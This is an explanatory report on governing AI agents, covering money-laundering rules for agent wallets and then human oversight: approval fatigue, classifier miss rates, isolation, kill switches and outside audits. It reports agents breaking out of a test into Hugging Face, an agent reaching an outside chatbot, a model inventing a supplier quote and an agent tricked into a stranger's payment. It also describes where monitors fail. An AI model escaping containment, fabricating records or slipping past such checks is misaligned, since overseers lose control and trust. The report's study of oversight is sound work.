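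A wallet provider's legal duties depend largely on whether it holds the keys that authorise payments. The US law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, counts a company that holds customers' cryptocurrency as a digital asset service provider, and the Treasury says such firms generally have anti-laundering duties. The Act excludes developers of software that lets users hold their own cryptocurrency. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposal from the US financial crime agency and the Treasury's sanctions office, would extend duties to permitted stablecoin issuers by treating them as financial institutions. BDO (2026) expects the final rule to take effect by 18 January 2027.

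Banks have the clearest duties. They must identify customers, comply with sanctions and report suspicious activity, and KPMG's *Your money, their agent* finds no exception for agents' payments in US rules. In the EU, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) took over the anti-money-laundering powers of the European Banking Authority (EBA) on 31 December 2025. AMLA will complete a common set of rules and directly supervise high-risk financial institutions, according to the EBA (2026).

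A self-funding agent with no owner would fit badly into this system. FATF has faced a similar problem with decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain provide services such as trading and lending. Its standards apply if someone controls the service, even if regulators can't tell who, but not if nobody does. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 had not identified any such service that the standards cover, and only two had licensed or registered one. This poor record suggests that regulators would also struggle to find the people behind agents, some of whom will be hiding.

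### Limits, screening and freezing

The available controls work at different points, so their value depends on who is causing the problem.

| Control | A criminal directs the agent | A lawful agent drifts | Someone tricks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Little use if the criminal sets them | Cap the amount involved | Cap the loss |
| Transaction screening | Can stop payments to known suspects | Can stop a payment the owner never considered | Can hold an unusual payment |
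| Freezing | Works while the money is within reach | Works while the money is within reach | May recover the victim's money |
| Agent identity | Leads to the owner, unless the identity is false | Tells the bank whom to contact | Identifies the agent's owner, but not the attacker |

Spending limits are the easiest protection for an honest owner to add, and one could have saved the 52 million tokens. The tea shop's code could also accept only payments that match a tea order and send refunds only to the account that paid, which would prevent the agent from accepting the stranger's commission. Marino and Juels also suggest requiring a second signature for some payments, although if the second signer is also an agent, it might fall for the same trick.

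Screening has to separate criminal agents from lawful ones that also behave unlike people. KPMG lists round-the-clock activity and bursts of tiny payments as warning signs, but a lawful agent that buys data may do both. Suppose one in 10,000 agents launders money, and a screening system flags 90% of the launderers and 1% of the other agents. Among a million agents, it would flag 90 launderers and 9,999 lawful agents, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. Banks would need to know what each agent normally does and who is responsible for it before they could act on such alerts.

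Of these controls, only freezing can recover money after it has left the victim's account. FATF describes a stablecoin issuer that froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group. The group then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. The freeze worked, but it also gave criminals a reason to look for money that nobody can freeze. Live Bitcoin News' *Treasury Backs Crypto Mixer Privacy in 2026 Report* (2026) reports that the US Treasury wants a "hold law". The term usually refers to a law that protects firms that briefly hold suspicious assets while they investigate. Such a law would give exchanges and other companies that hold customers' money more time to investigate, but would do little about a wallet that only its owner controls.

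### Identification or a total ban

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that agents need traceable identities. Ball expects self-funding agents with no owner to appear whatever governments do, partly because some well-funded people have said they intend to release them. Ball also expects some of these agents to turn to crime, but thinks a total ban would push lawful agents towards crime too by shutting them out of the legitimate economy, and that the war on drugs made the drug trade worse in a similar way.

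Ball proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier. If an agent acted for a person, everyone it dealt with could see whose agent it was. An agent with no owner could trade under its own identifier as long as it obeyed the law, but if it committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and freeze its assets. Ball would also bar ownerless agents from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

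One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that drug users exist whether or not drugs are legal, but an ownerless agent exists only if someone releases it or lets it escape. A ban that deterred some of those people would mean fewer such agents, including fewer criminal ones. That would make the ban useful even if, as Ball would reply, it probably can't stop everyone.

Identification gives an agent a reason to stay lawful only if companies catch misconduct quickly. Suppose an agent earns $14 a day from honest work, or about $5,100 a year, but could make $100 a day from fraud. With a 1% daily chance of being blacklisted, it would last 100 days on average and make about $10,000, so fraud would pay better. With a 5% daily chance, it would last 20 days on average and make about $2,000, which it could also lose if its funds were frozen.

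Privacy is a serious objection, because the system would require people to have unique identifiers too. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and suggests that a website could confirm that a user is human without learning who the user is. That protection does not extend to shopping. If every seller could see whose agent was buying, people could reveal medical or political purchases that they might otherwise have made in cash. *Treasury's GENIUS report is encouraging*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, also raises concerns about digital identity privacy in the Treasury's plans. One compromise would be a credential that proves an agent has a responsible owner but reveals the owner's name only under a court order.

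Evasion may be harder to solve, because the criminals who opened bank accounts with merged identities could register agents the same way. One of Ball's readers objected that knowing who is accountable for a decision doesn't establish that the decision was right. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system and doubts that the US government could lead the work.

For agents with owners, banks could start with the simpler "Know Your Agent" check that KPMG recommends, which records who built and operates each agent, what it may do and how to switch it off. This would work even if only some banks adopted it, because it builds on what they already know about their customers. A blacklisted agent without an owner, however, could register again under a new name. Requiring a large deposit, or a person to vouch for the agent, would make this harder, but a person who has to answer for what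 an agent does is much like an owner.

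## Oversight in practice: usage data, audits and company disclosures

Anyone responsible for an agent needs to know what it is doing and be able to stop it. The main forms of oversight act at different points in a run and catch different failures.

| Form of oversight | What it is meant to catch | In the tea shop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A single step that is costly or hard to undo | The owner signs off orders above €300 | The owner approves without reading |
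| Monitoring during a run | Trouble that builds up over many steps | An alert goes out when refunds pass 5% of sales | Nobody thought to look for that pattern |
| Limits on access | Damage from causes nobody foresaw | The card works only at the tea supplier | The job needs the access that makes it risky |
| Review afterwards | Slow failures and false success | The owner compares the agent's records with the bank statement every Monday | The harm is already done |
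| The power to stop | A run that has gone wrong despite everything else | The owner can cancel the card and end the program | Nobody decides to use it in time |

Limits on an agent's access work even when nobody is monitoring it. The other forms of oversight require a person or a program to notice something, so their value depends on how much information is available to check.

### How many decisions one person can make

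If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and sends 1% of them for approval, its owner has 20 decisions to make each day. If it sends 20%, the owner has 400. At half a minute per decision, the daily work takes ten minutes at the 1% rate and three hours and twenty minutes at the 20% rate. Supervising ten such agents at the 20% rate would take one person about 33 hours a day.

Waiting for the owner also slows the agent down. If the owner takes 40 minutes on average to reply and the agent can do nothing else in the meantime, even 20 decisions a day hold it up for more than 13 hours.

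Twenty decisions a day may be enough for an owner to oversee an agent if the scaffold refers the right actions to them. In a study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 2,000 actions a day would take 16 irreversible ones, and the owner could decide on each. But about half of the sample came from software engineering, where restoring a file can undo most mistakes. A larger share of a shop agent's actions would be irreversible, because it emails suppliers and pays bills all day.

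### How long agents run and when users step in

Anthropic's study measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that it came partly from users getting used to trusting the agent with more.

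Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

Most interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data show that experienced users are paying some attention, but not how many harmful actions those users stopped or how many they saw only afterwards.

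Agents also stop themselves to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and Opus 5 was not unsure when it invented a supplier's quote in the simulated vending business.

Among customers' own agents, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way. People appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest work.

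Cryptocurrency trading for profit was one group of actions that scored high for autonomy, though Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. Claude did all the classifying, and Anthropic could not see what its customers' staff checked later. The figures predate August 2026, when Claude Code's default settings changed.

### Approving by habit

Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe to approve, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

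An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives better evidence. Each tester did a coding job in a practice environment, and partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when the tester had answered 50 or more requests.

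The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the figure for real users may be higher than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue.

Many users had already stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

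Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. They may have rejected a plan only because they wanted something different, not because they spotted a danger, but they had to read it to decide that. A tea shop owner would probably think harder about a plan to spend €3,000 on a new range of oolong before Christmas than about the fortieth request that day to update a spreadsheet.

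### Letting a program approve

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends each action to a classifier, a model meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

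The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89.0%. The tired human testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through. If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, the share stopped would have risen only to 89.6%.

Other tests give very different error rates. Anthropic's earlier figures for auto mode, which Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes, were a 17% miss rate on real cases where an agent had overstepped and a 0.4% rate of blocking harmless actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used situations in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. On 128 of these, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

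The table applies these rates to an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day, assuming that one in 10,000 is dangerous. That makes 73 dangerous actions a year.

| Check | Share missed | Dangerous actions let through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers approving by hand | 86% | 63 |
| Auto mode on the same commands | 11% | 8 |
| Auto mode on real cases of overstepping | 17% | 12 |
| Auto mode on deliberately ambiguous cases | 81% | 59 |

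The classifier does well when a command is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user would have wanted. Open-ended goals produce many cases where it depends on the user. For example, deleting the customer database is clearly wrong, but whether a 40% discount is wrong depends on the owner's plans. The 81% figure comes from deliberately hard cases and an earlier version of auto mode, so it is too pessimistic an estimate for ordinary work.

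At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the same agent would also have eight harmless actions blocked every day, or 40 for each dangerous action it attempts. This is tolerable when the agent can try another way, but would be much less so if each block were referred to the owner.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people choose which mode to use, and may turn on manual approval for their riskiest work. The experiment is stronger evidence because it gave the testers and the classifier the same commands.

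Anthropic has a commercial reason to want Claude to interrupt people less often, because this makes the product more useful and increases sales. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What OpenAI changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Because the test was automated, no user was there to approve their actions. The company has since relied more on isolation, monitoring and a faster way to stop agents. It set out these measures on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

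OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no connection to the live internet. It says it cannot rely on a model's training to prevent harm at this stage, so it keeps the model inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out of this isolation, to find weaknesses before a model in training does. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

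Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company removed vulnerable shared services, including one that had carried the July agents' message board, and cut back on permanent access rights.

Once employees start using a model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so isolation no longer offers much protection. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before this use begins and monitors all of its use. Staff who use the coding agent Codex normally have to let an automatic reviewer check its risky actions.

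A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If Control Room fails, the model output stops too.

On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would take about 208 in that time, but fewer than one in 35 seconds. Deciding sooner to stop the job would therefore matter far more than cutting the 35-second delay to zero, as OpenAI is working to do. Stopping automatically when a model reaches the internet deals with this case, but someone still has to judge less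 clear-cut ones.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Permanent oversight also takes resources. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the controls announced in August add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. For a small business, oversight mostly takes the owner's time.

### The case for supervising by exception

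Supervising by exception means letting an agent proceed unless a rule or monitor flags something for a person. It is attractive mainly because it saves people's attention for the decisions that need it.

As a rough estimate from the testers' results, if an owner answers 400 requests a day and refuses 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, the owner refuses about 6.5% of dangerous requests overall. An owner who answers only 20 a day would refuse 17%. A filter that chose those 20 would therefore need to include only 38% of the dangerous actions to stop as many as the list of 400 did, even if that list included all of them.

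But 17% is still a very poor result. Reducing the number of requests helps only if each one requires a real decision from the owner and includes the cost and the alternatives, and if the owner has time to think about it. Otherwise people will approve requests by habit, even if there are 20 instead of 400.

The objection that people see problems too late is harder to answer. Some harm comes from a series of steps that each look fine. Twenty tea orders of €290 in one week would all pass a €300 limit and together cost €5,800. After several incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its internal use and reached a similar conclusion. It rebuilt its monitoring to examine what a whole sequence of actions was leading to, as well as whether each action was allowed.

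Other failures involve no single action that would set off an alarm. For example, Kimi K2.6 abandoned its simulated online shop and mostly did nothing after that, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy.

Regular reviews can catch slow failures, but only after a delay. If a failure is equally likely to begin on any day, a weekly review finds it after three and a half days on average and a monthly one after about fifteen. The owner can choose the interval by working out how much the agent could lose between reviews. A weekly review is enough for a shop that takes €60 a day. An agent that trades with borrowed money could lose everything within hours, so it needs a loss limit in code.

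On this evidence, supervision by exception is better than asking people to approve everything, at least for work with many small steps. It is safe only if the owner could tolerate the worst thing the agent can do between reviews. A payment to a stranger or a promise to a customer may be impossible to undo by the next review, so requiring approval beforehand is still worth the delay for such actions.

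### What outsiders have checked

Most of what the public knows about oversight comes from the companies that sell agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, reviewed public documents on 30 widely used agents. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but customers can't distinguish them from developers that ran none.

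Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much more than most, and outsiders have tested some of their claims:

| Claim | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocks dangerous actions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Missed 12% of simulated attacks, then 7% after Anthropic made changes |
| Auto mode resists hidden instructions | Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic | None of 720 attempts succeeded |
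| OpenAI monitors its internal agents | METR and Redwood Research | Found gaps in the system as it stood in July |
| OpenAI can stop a job in 35 seconds | No published outside test | Unknown |
| Risk from Anthropic's models is low | METR | Agreed, with serious doubts about the evidence |

The Trajectory Labs result is less impressive than it looks. The 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and repeats tend to end the same way. If each scenario is counted only once, seeing no successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Even with auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models.

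In October, Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps affecting its live safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report also disclosed a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that nobody had noticed for eleven months. A monitor that isn't working can look the same as one that has found nothing, so someone has to test it periodically.

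Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess matched Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models was low, but they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

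An argument that models are safe because they can't yet do enough damage gets weaker as models become more capable, while an argument based on good monitoring could hold for several generations of models. The finding also concerns only catastrophes, and an agent far too weak to cause one can still ruin a shop.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for a later assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement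 because METR has less reason to favour Anthropic, but nobody else can check the reasoning.

Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify or refute, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The 35-second halt is an exception to the first point, because an outsider could easily test it by timing it.

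### The European duty and the Californian lawsuit

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which the permission experiment measured. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

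The duty depends on what an agent is used for. The Act classes choosing whom to hire as high-risk, but not reordering tea, so an agent that interviewed applicants in the EU as Luna did in San Francisco would probably be covered. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws.

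The law does not specify how many decisions one person can reasonably handle. An owner who spent three hours a day approving 400 requests would still have a complete record of human approval. To find out whether the oversight was real, a regulator would need to check how often the owner refused requests and, ideally, test whether the owner would catch a planted mistake.

California is relying on liability after the event. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta said he rejects "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." According to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were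 dangerous. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

California calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety. Lawyers have used it against polluters and makers of lead paint. It is a much less familiar claim against a company whose agents broke into another company's computers, and no court has yet ruled on it in this case. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

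An owner who never reads an agent's records may escape a money-laundering charge, which requires knowledge, but could still lose a case based on foreseeability, which depends on what a sensible owner should have expected. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected agents to break out of a test.

The same reasoning could discourage companies from searching for incidents, because each one a developer finds and publishes helps show that the next was foreseeable. OpenAI and Anthropic both found further incidents only because they searched. A court could weaken this disincentive by counting missing records more heavily against a company than records of problems it found and fixed.
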